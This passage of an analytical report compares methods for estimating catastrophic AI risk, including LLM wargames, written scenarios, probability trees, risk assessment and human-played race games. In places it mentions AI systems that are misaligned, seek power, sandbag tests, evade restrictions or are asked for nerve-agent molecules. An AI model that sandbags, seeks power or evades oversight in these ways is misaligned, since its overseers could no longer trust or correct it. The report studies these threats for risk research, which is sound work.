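With $\bar p$ at 50 percent and $\sigma$ at 15 points, a thousand runs of one prompt have a standard error of about 15 points. Splitting the thousand runs evenly across twenty prompts reduces it to under 4 points. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) takes several of these precautions. It repeats its questions, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios.

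### A simulated race between AI laboratories

A proof of concept from 2026 applies the method to the race for AGI. In the simulation, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete for computing power, capital and influence, and a language model from each company plays that company. Each step represents a year, in which each company takes up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor.

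Code enforces limits on resources, and panels of three language models adjudicate the rest. One panel checks each proposed action against the rules, another scores overall prosperity and each company's conduct, and a third updates the priorities of the US and Chinese governments. The developers found that earlier judge models struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce the limits, but that newer ones could handle it.

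In dozens of three-year runs, a breakthrough in AI alignment led companies to be more open, and partial nationalisation led them to gather resources. Runs in which companies could message one another had higher prosperity scores. The developers have not yet analysed these preliminary results statistically, and they say that three steps are too few to support claims about how the race ends. The simulation also leaves out the problem of hidden progress, because all the companies report their actions truthfully.

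A model also probably cannot stand in for the company that built it. Anthropic trains Claude to be a helpful assistant, and that training does not make Claude choose as Anthropic's executives would. The most informative result may be that behaviour depended heavily on how the score weighted a company's resources against its conduct. The scoring rule had reintroduced the reward function, since companies bought more computing power when resources had more weight, and sent more honest messages and showed more restraint when conduct did.

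### Five failure modes and a safety case

In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) objects to relying on such simulations for real decisions. When language models both play the actors and adjudicate the outcomes, their text determines "what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality". Matlin names five ways this can fail. The table illustrates them with invented cases from an AI race.

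| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A ministry that already wants to race cites a simulation as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can find out why the adjudicator ruled that an inspection had failed |
| Role collapse | The models playing a laboratory, its regulator and a foreign rival all start to reason alike |
| Escalation through adjudication | The adjudicator turns a late report into a treaty violation, and the players respond to the violation |
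| Failure of strategic imagination | No player thinks of the unusual move that a real government would have made |

Matlin concludes that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Matlin's view, neither ordinary benchmarks nor the wargames themselves can provide one, and the proper use of these wargames for now is to stress-test language models that may influence decisions.

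An auditor would at least need complete records. *Humans Are More Diverse* shows this is feasible, since its program saves every prompt, reply, retry, change of state and random seed. Records would help most against opaque adjudication and escalation through adjudication, because a reader could find the step where a late report became a violation. They would help less with a failure of imagination, because the log would not show it.

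### The case for calibrated players

Payne accepts that language models differ from people but calls simulation a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided that researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* argues that the obstacles can be addressed, and suggests more detailed descriptions of context and further training on social science data.

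*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* argues against substituting simulations for human subjects, but it reports that GPT-4's simulated answers correlate strongly with the effects of hundreds of experimental treatments on people. Some of those results appeared after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. But simulated respondents fail tests of whether their answers stay stable over time and under rewording. The paper reconciles the two findings by separating prediction from substitution. A model may predict the result of an experiment without reproducing the process that led people to behave that way.

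Language models that play stakeholders are hardest to calibrate against human behaviour in the scenarios that matter most to analysts of catastrophic risk. An article in Defense One (2025) argued that AI players are relatively sound for running many versions of a familiar game, because people can cross-check the results. The closest human data for a race to superintelligence come from experiments with small stakes, and a model that behaves like the people in those experiments may not behave like a government in a real emergency.

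Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace people in expert wargames, because the models have no personal grudge against the facilitator or liking for particular players, they recall more than any official could, and nobody knows enough about how people forget to imitate it. Designers can imitate some human traits, as Payne's program did by making older events fade from the models' memories, except for major betrayals. But if nobody has measured how officials forget, the rate at which memories fade is another parameter that designers have to invent.

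Panda and Reddie think the whole comparison is a mistake, because language models that play wargames provide data on language models, not on people. They would instead use the models to write scenarios, help people anticipate an adversary's responses and analyse notes after a game. Their objection loses its force, however, when the simulated stakeholder is an AI system or an official who relies on one. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games in which intelligence officers test AI assistants before using them in their work. The model in the game can be the same one the officers would use, though it may behave differently when the stakes are real.

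### Finding the source of escalation

People who agree that language models escalate disagree about why. Panda and Reddie point to training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and little of the literature explains how to accept defeat. Training data of this kind would contain many more arguments for escalating than for backing down.

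League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation by AI players comes from the design of the games. They placed two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, in a militarised border crisis and let the AI players set their own aims. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes occurred only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

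League and Dawson don't claim that their results are conclusive. They ran each version only a few times, and three runs without a nuclear strike would be compatible with a true strike rate as high as 63 percent. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players had no assigned goals at first, and they could write any move instead of picking from a menu. Either difference could explain the restraint. For instance, a menu that includes nuclear options might make players more likely to consider them.

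They call for controlled experiments. The simplest would cross the two differences, keeping the crisis, the models and the wording otherwise the same:

| | Menu of actions | Free-form moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit objective** | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| **No assigned objective** | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

Escalation should fall from the top row to the bottom if the objective causes it, and from left to right if the menu does. If it stays high in all four conditions, the training data become a more likely explanation, and the next step would be to compare models trained on different texts. The experiment needs about 90 games per condition, or 360 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between escalation rates of 50 and 70 percent. In the free-form games, people would also need to classify the moves without knowing which condition they came from. Otherwise,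 a language model's judgment of what counts as escalation could create the difference that the experiment is meant to measure.

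## How simulation runs compare with written scenarios, probability trees and games with human players

Most people who study catastrophic risk from AI use written scenarios, probability trees, or games in which people play governments and companies, rather than simulations. These methods need different inputs and are used to answer different questions.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What comes out | Question it suits best |
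|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs | Actors, rewards, choice rules and a transition rule | The share of runs with each ending | How do repeated reactions change the odds? |
| Written scenario | One sequence of events | A story | Could this happen, and who would be involved? |
| Probability tree | A list of premises with a probability for each | One probability, or a spread of them | Which premise do people disagree about? |
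| Probabilistic risk assessment | Hazards, pathways to harm and evidence about one system | Rough levels of likelihood and severity | Which dangers of this system come first? |
| Scenario bundle | Each actor's aims, fears and ranking of outcomes | A predicted path for each starting event | What would actors do if they looked ahead? |
| Game with human players | Roles, a situation and a judge | A record of what people tried | Which moves has the analyst missed? |

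### One path in detail

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is probably the best-known written scenario about advanced AI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Late in the story, a committee must decide whether to slow down after finding signs that the newest system is misaligned. The story then splits into two endings, one for each decision.

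Neither ending comes with a frequency, and the two aren't necessarily equally likely. Every added detail also makes a story less probable. If a story has twenty steps, each with a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, its overall probability is about 12 percent. The run traced earlier in the two-laboratory race had a probability of only about 0.1 percent, although about one run in 15 ended the same way. A reader who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is needs the one-in-15 figure, which adds up the probabilities of every history with that ending. A single story can't provide that figure, though insurers sometimes attach loss estimates to such stories.

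A written scenario is better than a simulation at identifying which people and institutions would be involved. The two-laboratory model has no oversight committee because nobody included one, and a million runs would not reveal the omission. Someone writing a story about the same events can notice it in an afternoon by asking who has the authority to stop a training run.

Scenario planners write several stories and test a strategy against all of them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, argues that forecasting has worked badly for AI. It cites a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters debated for months without their estimates of AI risk converging.

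The number of possible futures grows very quickly with the number of variables. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield whose variables allow 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield assessed the law against one variable at a time, which can miss the effect of combinations. For example, fast progress may be bad in general but good if AI turns out to be easy to align. Kilian and colleagues, whose study had 14 variables and 15,116,544 combinations, surveyed experts, used a computer to find four clusters in the answers, and wrote a story for each. The stories summarise what the experts expect, so they are only as accurate as the experts' predictions.

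### Multiplying premises

A probability tree starts from an argument instead of a story. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 if six premises are all true. Each estimate in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's original estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
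| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building such AI without a tendency to seek power is much harder than building a flawed but attractive version | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until people permanently lose power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. The MTAIR project, short for Modelling Transformative AI Risk, turned this argument into an interactive model. Users can enter their own six numbers or those of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. To represent disagreement among the reviewers, the model can treat each premise's probability $p_k$ as uncertain:

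$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\sim\text{Normal}(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2).$$

Here $\sigma_k$ reflects how far apart the reviewers' answers are. The result is a distribution over probabilities (a second-order distribution). It resembles the spread of $\hat p_i$ in nested sampling, but it comes from differences between reviewers rather than from different starts of a simulation.

As the model widens the distributions around Carlsmith's estimates, the median probability of catastrophe falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the mean hardly changes. The mean is the right figure for anyone who wants a single probability, so the fall in the median does not show that greater uncertainty lowers the risk.

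A smaller example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises, and for each premise half the experts say 10 percent and half say 90. If the model draws the two answers independently, the probability of catastrophe is 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent, all equally likely. The median is 9 percent and the mean is 25. If the argument is rewritten so that survival requires two conditions with the same spread of answers, the median probability of catastrophe becomes 91 percent and the mean 75. The median thus understates the risk in the first version and overstates it in the second.

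Drawing the answers independently, as the MTAIR model does, is a more serious problem because it can change the mean. If the same experts are pessimistic about both premises, the product is either 1 or 81 percent, and the mean is 41 percent instead of the 25 percent that independent draws give. A few reviewers were also reluctant to accept the six-premise breakdown, and no choice of six numbers can represent their view.

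A probability tree is most useful for finding where people disagree. Two people whose totals differ by a factor of ten can compare their six numbers and find the one that causes the gap, which is much harder with a simulation that has dozens of interacting rules.

A probability tree is poorly suited to actors who keep reacting to one another. The probability of the fourth premise, for example, depends on whether developers have already deployed well-behaved AI for defence, whether an earlier accident frightened governments into acting, and whether rivals moved abroad in response. An assessor has to average over all these histories mentally and write down one number, which doesn't show how the actors reacted to one another.

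The assessor could add a branch for every reaction, but the tree would soon become unmanageable. In an 18-step version of the two-laboratory race, each step has four combinations of moves, so the full tree has about 23 billion points at which the laboratories choose. A simulation handles all of these points with one choice rule, because the rule depends only on the present state and many histories lead to the same state. An analyst could merge the branches of a tree in the same way, but the result would be a scenario model.

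Convergence Analysis makes a related criticism of a larger MTAIR diagram, which connects 26 variables to the probability of catastrophe. It argues that building such a diagram requires getting a lot right in advance, and that a simple diagram of inferences probably can't capture complex, unprecedented dynamics.

### Methods from reactor safety

Engineers use a more developed form of the probability tree, called probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core. The arithmetic depends on known failure rates. If each of two backup pumps fails once in 100 demands, independently of the other, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands.

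*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this doesn't carry over directly. A modern AI model has no separate parts like pumps, so there are no component failure rates to combine. It may also find and exploit failure modes its designers never thought of. The paper compares assessing such a model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

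In this version, assessors work through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They trace pathways from each aspect to harm in society, then rate each risk's likelihood and severity. The ratings are broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because nobody has the data for exact probabilities. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

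Giving probabilities as bands is more honest than giving them as decimals, but the bands widen quickly when an assessor multiplies them. If a pathway has three steps, each with a probability between 1 and 10 percent, the whole pathway has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand.

The method is well suited to a company deciding whether to release a particular system, since it can combine test results, expert opinion and earlier incidents. A simulation of competing companies uses little of that detail. But the assessment includes a rival's reaction to the release, and the company's reaction to the rival, only if an assessor writes them into a pathway. If assessors don't think of a price war or a rushed launch, they will leave out the risk from it.

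### Aims, fears and looking ahead

The political scientist Amos Perlmutter and the game theorist Reinhard Selten developed scenario bundle analysis, which focuses on how actors react, at a workshop in West Germany in October 1976. Nakamura and Okada (1978), in *国際関係の結果予測の展開形ゲーム*, a Japanese account of the method, report that eleven political, economic and military experts spent a week studying the Persian Gulf. The experts identified 22 actors, including Iraq, the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization. They listed and ranked each actor's aims (such as control of a territory) and fears (such as an attack by a neighbour).

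The experts then considered 46 possible opening moves and 13 events outside any actor's control. They built 14 bundles from the plausible ones. Each bundle is a tree of moves and responses that starts from a different move or event.

The experts solved each tree by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. In one tree, Saudi Arabia could seize the Emirates, Iran could intervene, and the United States could then mediate. The experts first judged that the United States would mediate and that, given this, Iran would prefer intervening to doing nothing. Saudi Arabia and Iran could avoid the intervention and mediation by signing a defence treaty under which Iran accepted the seizure, and the experts judged that both would prefer to sign. They then considered whether Saudi Arabia would seize the Emirates at all. At each stage they compared only the endings that were still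 possible, so they did not have to rank every ending for every actor.

Perlmutter and Selten avoided exact payoffs because, as Nakamura and Okada explain, nobody had a reliable way to measure them in such conflicts. A specialist on Iran can say that Tehran would prefer a treaty to a war, but would have to make up a number for how much more. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) also avoids exact payoffs, and adds beliefs, intentions and commitments to the original aims and fears.

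A ranking of outcomes is enough for backward induction if nothing happens by chance, but not for weighing a small risk of disaster. Suppose a government ranks winning a race first, mutual restraint second and catastrophe third. We can't tell from this ranking whether it would race if racing carried a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, because that depends on how much worse catastrophe is than restraint. Pitz and Ferraz allow the analyst to assume which chance events occur, or to add a rule for decisions under uncertainty. One such rule, maximin, chooses the action with the best worst case and needs only a ranking. But under maximin this government would never race, whether the risk was 15 percent or one in a billion. In a simulation, the analyst has to put a number on the loss. That number may be wrong, but it allows the size of the risk to affect the decision.

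### The most rational path and the most likely one

Pitz and Ferraz distinguish the most rational path through a tree, found by backward induction, from the most likely path, which has the highest product of branch probabilities. In their example the two are the same path, with a first branch of 0.7 and a second of 0.8, for a product of 0.56.

The two paths can differ, as the two-country race shows. Each country gets 6 if both hold back and 3 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 5 and its rival gets 1. If one country moves first and the other responds, the second does best by copying the first. The first country can foresee this, so the most rational path is for both to hold back.

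But suppose the first country's leaders distrust the rival and have only a 40 percent chance of holding back, and the second country follows the logit rule with $\lambda=1$. The second country then copies restraint 73 percent of the time and acceleration 88 percent of the time. Mutual restraint has a probability of 0.4 × 0.73, or 29 percent, and mutual acceleration 0.6 × 0.88, or 53 percent. Pitz and Ferraz interpret a gap like this as a sign of misperception, trouble making commitments, or pressure to escalate. A mediator can use the gap to decide where to intervene, since the problem here is the first country's distrust rather than a conflict of interests.

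The most likely path doesn't always lead to the most likely ending. Suppose a laboratory races with probability 60 percent, and its rival then has three equally likely responses, all of which end in catastrophe. Each of those paths has a probability of 20 percent. If the laboratory instead pauses, its rival also pauses 90 percent of the time, and that path ends safely with a probability of 36 percent. The most likely path is the safe one, although catastrophe happens at least 60 percent of the time. An ensemble of runs avoids this mistake because it counts how often each ending occurs. Finding the most likely path also requires a probability for every branch, which brings back much of the precision the method was meant to avoid.

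Another advantage of backward induction over simultaneous play is that it gives a single answer. Nakamura and Okada prove that every bundle has exactly one solution if no actor is indifferent between two endings. In the two-country race with simultaneous moves, restraint and acceleration were both stable. The single answer comes from assuming that actors move one at a time and see earlier moves. Pitz and Ferraz suggest that the actor most affected by the last move should go next, which is a sensible rule but still one the analyst chooses.

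### A revolution that the experts ruled out

The Gulf workshop also gives a rare chance to compare the method's results with real events. In the Nobel Prize's interview *Reinhard Selten* (2004), Selten recalled that the experts had good reasons for considering a revolution in Iran very unlikely, but it happened. He called mass movements a weak point of the method.

The method covered revolutions as internal events, with ratings from "almost certain not to happen" to at least moderately probable. The experts' judgement was wrong, and the method amplified the error because analysts don't build a tree for an event that experts dismiss. In a simulation, an event with a 2 percent probability would occur in about 200 of 10,000 runs, and an analyst could study it there. If the experts had set the probability at zero, the simulation would have missed the event too.

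Evidence from other conflicts suggests caution about expert judgement in general. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* compared two ways of predicting the decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Accuracy was 46 percent when experts listed similar past cases and rated how similar they were, and an administrator then derived the forecast from those cases. This method is hard to apply to superintelligence because there are few similar past cases.

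### Forty-three games

Intelligence Rising is a game in which four teams play two governments and two technology companies racing towards transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. On each turn, a team picks up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies. Teams commit without seeing one another's choices and can keep actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

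Twelve patterns recurred across the games. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Espionage was widespread, and some teams signed safety agreements that they secretly broke. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

Such moves are the main thing a modeller can learn from the games. None of the race models described earlier allows a losing company to sabotage the winner, but players facing defeat repeatedly thought of it. Several teams also often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. For illustration, if each of three systems had an 80 percent chance of being safe, all three would be safe only 51 percent of the time.

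It would be a mistake to count the endings and report a probability of catastrophe, for several reasons:

- The players were not a random sample of anyone. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or were training to. None of this shows how a president would act.
- Three facilitators ran the games, had helped design them, and also wrote the paper. They judged the players' moves and shared lessons with one another, so the games aren't independent.
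- Dice usually decided whether the final AI was safe. The share of good endings therefore depends partly on odds that the facilitators chose.
- The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 games. For the rest they relied on memory and, in some cases, a report to the client.

The designers also wrote the rules so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, which partly explains the finding that governments fall behind. The sabotage is more informative, because no rule required it.

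More careful sampling would still leave the estimates imprecise. Even with 43 independent games and perfectly chosen players, the estimated frequency of an ending that occurs half the time would have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. Language models can play far more games than people, but using them introduces the problems described in the previous section.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game mainly to teach, and it can do that without producing a probability. Players experience how little time a government has to react, which a percentage doesn't convey.

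### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies also hold exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They expect the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

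These exercises begin after the catastrophe, so they can't show how likely it is. They explore what would follow, for instance whether Congress would try to shut AI down and whether it could, given how many models anyone can already download. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Many insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, but nothing in the report suggests that this forecast came from the exercises.

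A simulation could vary some of the planners' assumptions. For example, planners reportedly expect Democrats in Congress to move quickly against AI. An analyst could simulate the same aftermath with a quick response, a slow response and no response, and see which companies' plans depend on that expectation.

### Using the methods together

The methods can support one another. For example, players use sabotage in Intelligence Rising, but the two-laboratory model lacks that move, so modellers could add it. Experts can use a scenario bundle to help decide when a losing laboratory would prefer sabotage to defeat, and a risk assessment to collect evidence on how often sabotage leads to war. Modellers can then run the simulation to test how the laboratories' choices and the risk of war interact.

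In the version without feedback in which the laboratories know only the average danger, the probability of catastrophe is 12.4 percent. Suppose that whenever one laboratory is careful while its rival is fast, the careful one has a 25 percent chance of attacking before the next step. The attack forces the rival to move carefully for one step, which may make it fall behind and attack in turn. An attack may also start a war, which counts as a catastrophe too.

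| Chance that an attack starts a war | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 14.1% |

Sabotage that never leads to war makes the race slightly safer, because it slows down a laboratory that might have had an accident. But if the chance that it leads to war is above about 2 percent, sabotage increases the total risk. If the risk assessment can only narrow this chance to between 1 and 10 percent, we can't tell whether sabotage raises or lowers the total risk. Evidence on how past acts of sabotage escalated might settle the question.

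## What the runs can and cannot establish about catastrophic risk

On their own, the runs in the sabotage example support only the conclusion that sabotage can make a race slightly safer if attacks never lead to war. An analyst also needs evidence from outside the model to say whether sabotage would add to the total risk in reality.

The public mostly hears estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the kind of claim that needs the most outside evidence and is easy to repeat without the assumptions behind it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered in September 2026 that AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn more than 110 million views.

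### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example from the two-laboratory race | What the runs must show | What outside evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This path is possible, given the assumptions | Making fast moves less dangerous can raise the total risk | One case in which it happens | That real actors could meet the assumptions on which the path relies |
| This factor matters more than that one | It matters more whether laboratories know the danger than whether they react to falling behind | A larger effect over the plausible range of each factor | Realistic ranges, and the right structure |
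| This policy does better across many assumptions | A fine lowers the risk more than disclosure does | The same ranking in nearly all versions of the model | That the versions cover the ways the world might differ, and that the policy would work as modelled |
| The probability of catastrophe is $p$ | 12.4 percent | A small sampling error | The right starting distribution, choice rules and transition rule, and an estimate of whatever the model leaves out |

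Showing that something is possible is most useful when it refutes a general rule, such as the rule that making a technology safer always lowers the total risk. The two-laboratory race shows that this rule has exceptions. Whether AI companies are an exception depends on how strongly they respond to danger, which the runs can't show. Runs also can't establish that a path is impossible, because a path that never appears may be rare, or the program may not allow it.

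Rankings of factors can change with the structure of the model. For example, the ranking in the table reverses if the laboratories believe that holding back doesn't reduce the danger. They then ignore information about the danger, so even a tiny feedback effect matters more than that information.

### Structural uncertainty

Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether a model has the right actors, actions, variables and rules. Analysts who are unsure of a number can draw it from a distribution, but if they are unsure of the structure, they can only compare the structures that somebody has thought of and programmed.

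The table does this for the two-laboratory race without feedback. It compares two policies, a fine and disclosure. The fine takes 20 from a laboratory whose fast move causes a catastrophe, on top of the 20 it already loses. Disclosure tells both laboratories the true danger, when otherwise they would know only the average. Each entry is the probability of catastrophe.

| Version of the model | No policy | Fine | Disclosure |
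|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Laboratories respond weakly to rewards ($\lambda=0.5$) | 10.6% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Laboratories always take the better action | 18.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Laboratories think the danger is the same whatever they do | 16.6% | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Laboratories don't expect to have to pay the fine | 12.4% | 12.4% | 8.5% |

Without a policy, the risk ranges from 10.6 to 18.5 percent across the five versions, and more runs would not help an analyst choose between them. The fine does better than disclosure in the first four versions and worse in the last, but neither policy raises the risk in any of them. The analyst can therefore defend the claim that both policies are harmless more firmly than the claim that the fine is better, and either claim more firmly than any percentage in the table. A sixth version could still show that one of the policies raises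 the risk. In Ding's model of safety warnings, for example, disclosing a danger can make a rival speed up.

Someone who insists on a single probability has to weight the structures:

$$p=\sum_m w_m\,p_m+w_0\,p_0.$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability of catastrophe under structure $m$, $w_m$ is the probability that this structure is adequate, and $w_0$ is the probability that none is. The runs provide no information about $p_0$, the risk in that case. If the risk averages 12.4 percent across the available structures and $w_0$ is 30 percent, the total risk could be anywhere from 8.7 to 38.7 percent.

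The last term matters even more when the model's figure is tiny. Suppose a model gives a probability of catastrophe of one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

Anyone who reports a probability of catastrophe from an ensemble assumes that the model can represent every important route to disaster, that it would match reality if someone could check, and that a model realistic enough to be relevant is still simple enough to analyse. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

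### Events the model has no place for

No number of runs will produce an action or event that the program doesn't contain. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides the catastrophes that matter to an analyst into three groups: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". The procedure it proposes is meant to move events from the third group into the second before they happen.

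The runs are modelled on an exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the wind carried the caesium about ten kilometres to the northeast. Nothing like this had ever happened, but the details let an insurer work out which of its customers would make a claim.

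Carpenter and colleagues would turn such exercises into a routine for advanced AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.
2. A separate community of underwriters, people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
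5. It publishes the story and the revised estimate of risk.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process, for as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds the cost.

In one story, a terrorist asks an AI system for lethal molecules that are cheap to make, produces a nerve agent in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use. A useful story includes at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. Here, the AI company could report the request, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the ingredients. A modeller could add the attack and the report to a simulation as new actions and set their probabilities from the underwriters' estimates.

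Separating the writer from the underwriter is meant to limit exaggeration. Someone whose job is to write frightening stories may come to believe them, but an underwriter who had no part in the writing can say that the event would almost never happen.

The main result is mathematical. Carpenter and colleagues compare this procedure with an analyst who relies on past events and notices imagined risk $k$ only with probability $\pi_k$. Compared with the procedure's estimate, that analyst's estimate of expected losses is off by

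$$\sum_k(\pi_k-1)\,\hat\lambda_k\,\hat\xi_k,$$

where $\hat\lambda_k$ is the underwriters' estimate of how often the event happens and $\hat\xi_k$ is their estimate of the average loss. The sum is negative unless the analyst notices everything. For example, take one imagined event with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $200 billion, and another with a probability of 1 in 500 and a loss of $50 billion. Together they add $300 million a year to expected losses. An analyst who notices each with probability 25 percent counts only $75 million of this on average.

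This is weaker support than it may seem, because the formula measures error against the underwriters' own estimate rather than the true loss. If the true loss were $60 million, the analyst who never speculated would be much closer. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious underwriters could raise false alarms, and that nobody can check an estimated loss against an event that hasn't occurred. They have not tested the procedure, and they say that testing it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

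Their proof also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, although they expect real attacks to come in clusters after someone discovers a new method. A hostile AI system might prefer actions that people haven't imagined, which is a reason to keep some of the stories secret. However many stories the agency writes, it can't know how many are missing. The procedure should reduce $w_0$, but an agency that has worked through hundreds of stories may become overconfident that it has reduced $w_0$ to zero.

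### No past catastrophes to test against

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past ones, because there are none. The usual reply is that analysts can test parts of the model and learn from near misses. Experiments with people can test the model's rule for how people make choices, technical evaluations can test an AI system's capabilities, and records of past incidents can show how often safeguards fail.

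Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters. In the earlier example, a laboratory hides a dangerous test result (10 percent), the regulator misses it (5 percent) and the last safeguard fails (2 percent). Out of 1,000 dangerous results, we would expect the laboratory to hide 100 and the regulator to miss five of those, but we would expect only 0.1 catastrophes. We could therefore use good records to test the first two probabilities long before any catastrophe.

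The records would provide the least evidence about the last safeguard, which separates a near miss from a catastrophe, because it would have faced only five tests. Even if it held all five times, its true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, more than twenty times the assumed figure.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for learning from an accident that stopped short of the worst case. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply probabilistic methods systematically to reactor accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues report that such a sequence had been hard to predict with older methods, while probabilistic methods were well suited to modelling it. They say the accident validated the probabilistic approach.

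An accident can confirm that analysts were able to represent the path that led to it, but a single accident is weak evidence of whether their probabilities are right. Suppose a study estimates one serious accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and one occurs within the first 500. If the estimate is right, the probability of an accident that early is about 5 percent. The accident therefore suggests that the estimate is too low, but doesn't show by how much.

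Testing parts separately can also miss problems that arise when they interact. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers can't establish it by assessing each component in isolation. A choice rule that fits players in a laboratory experiment and a transition rule that fits past software failures may still mispredict what happens when companies react to a failure under political pressure. A capable AI system may also deliberately do badly in a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

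### Could a realistic model be too complex to analyse?

Adding detail may not resolve these objections. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) argues that a model detailed enough to be informative about human extinction may be too complex to analyse.

Kovarik and colleagues consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The hypothesis doesn't imply that any real AI will pursue a goal that hard. They ask what a model must contain before anyone can use it to evaluate arguments for the hypothesis, and they take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

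A story about a rocket illustrates the method. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model can help them judge his objection even if it is wrong about many other things, as long as the Moon moves in it.

The case for extinction has four premises, and each imposes a condition on the model.

| Premise | Reason for it | What the model needs | A model that fails |
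|---|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics | The things people care about must not be basic elements of the model | One in which the AI has two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a flawed goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings | It can use almost anything as a resource | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
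| Enough disruption would kill everyone | People depend on their bodies and their environment, and might resist | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI | The world offers many ways around them | At least one such way exists | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

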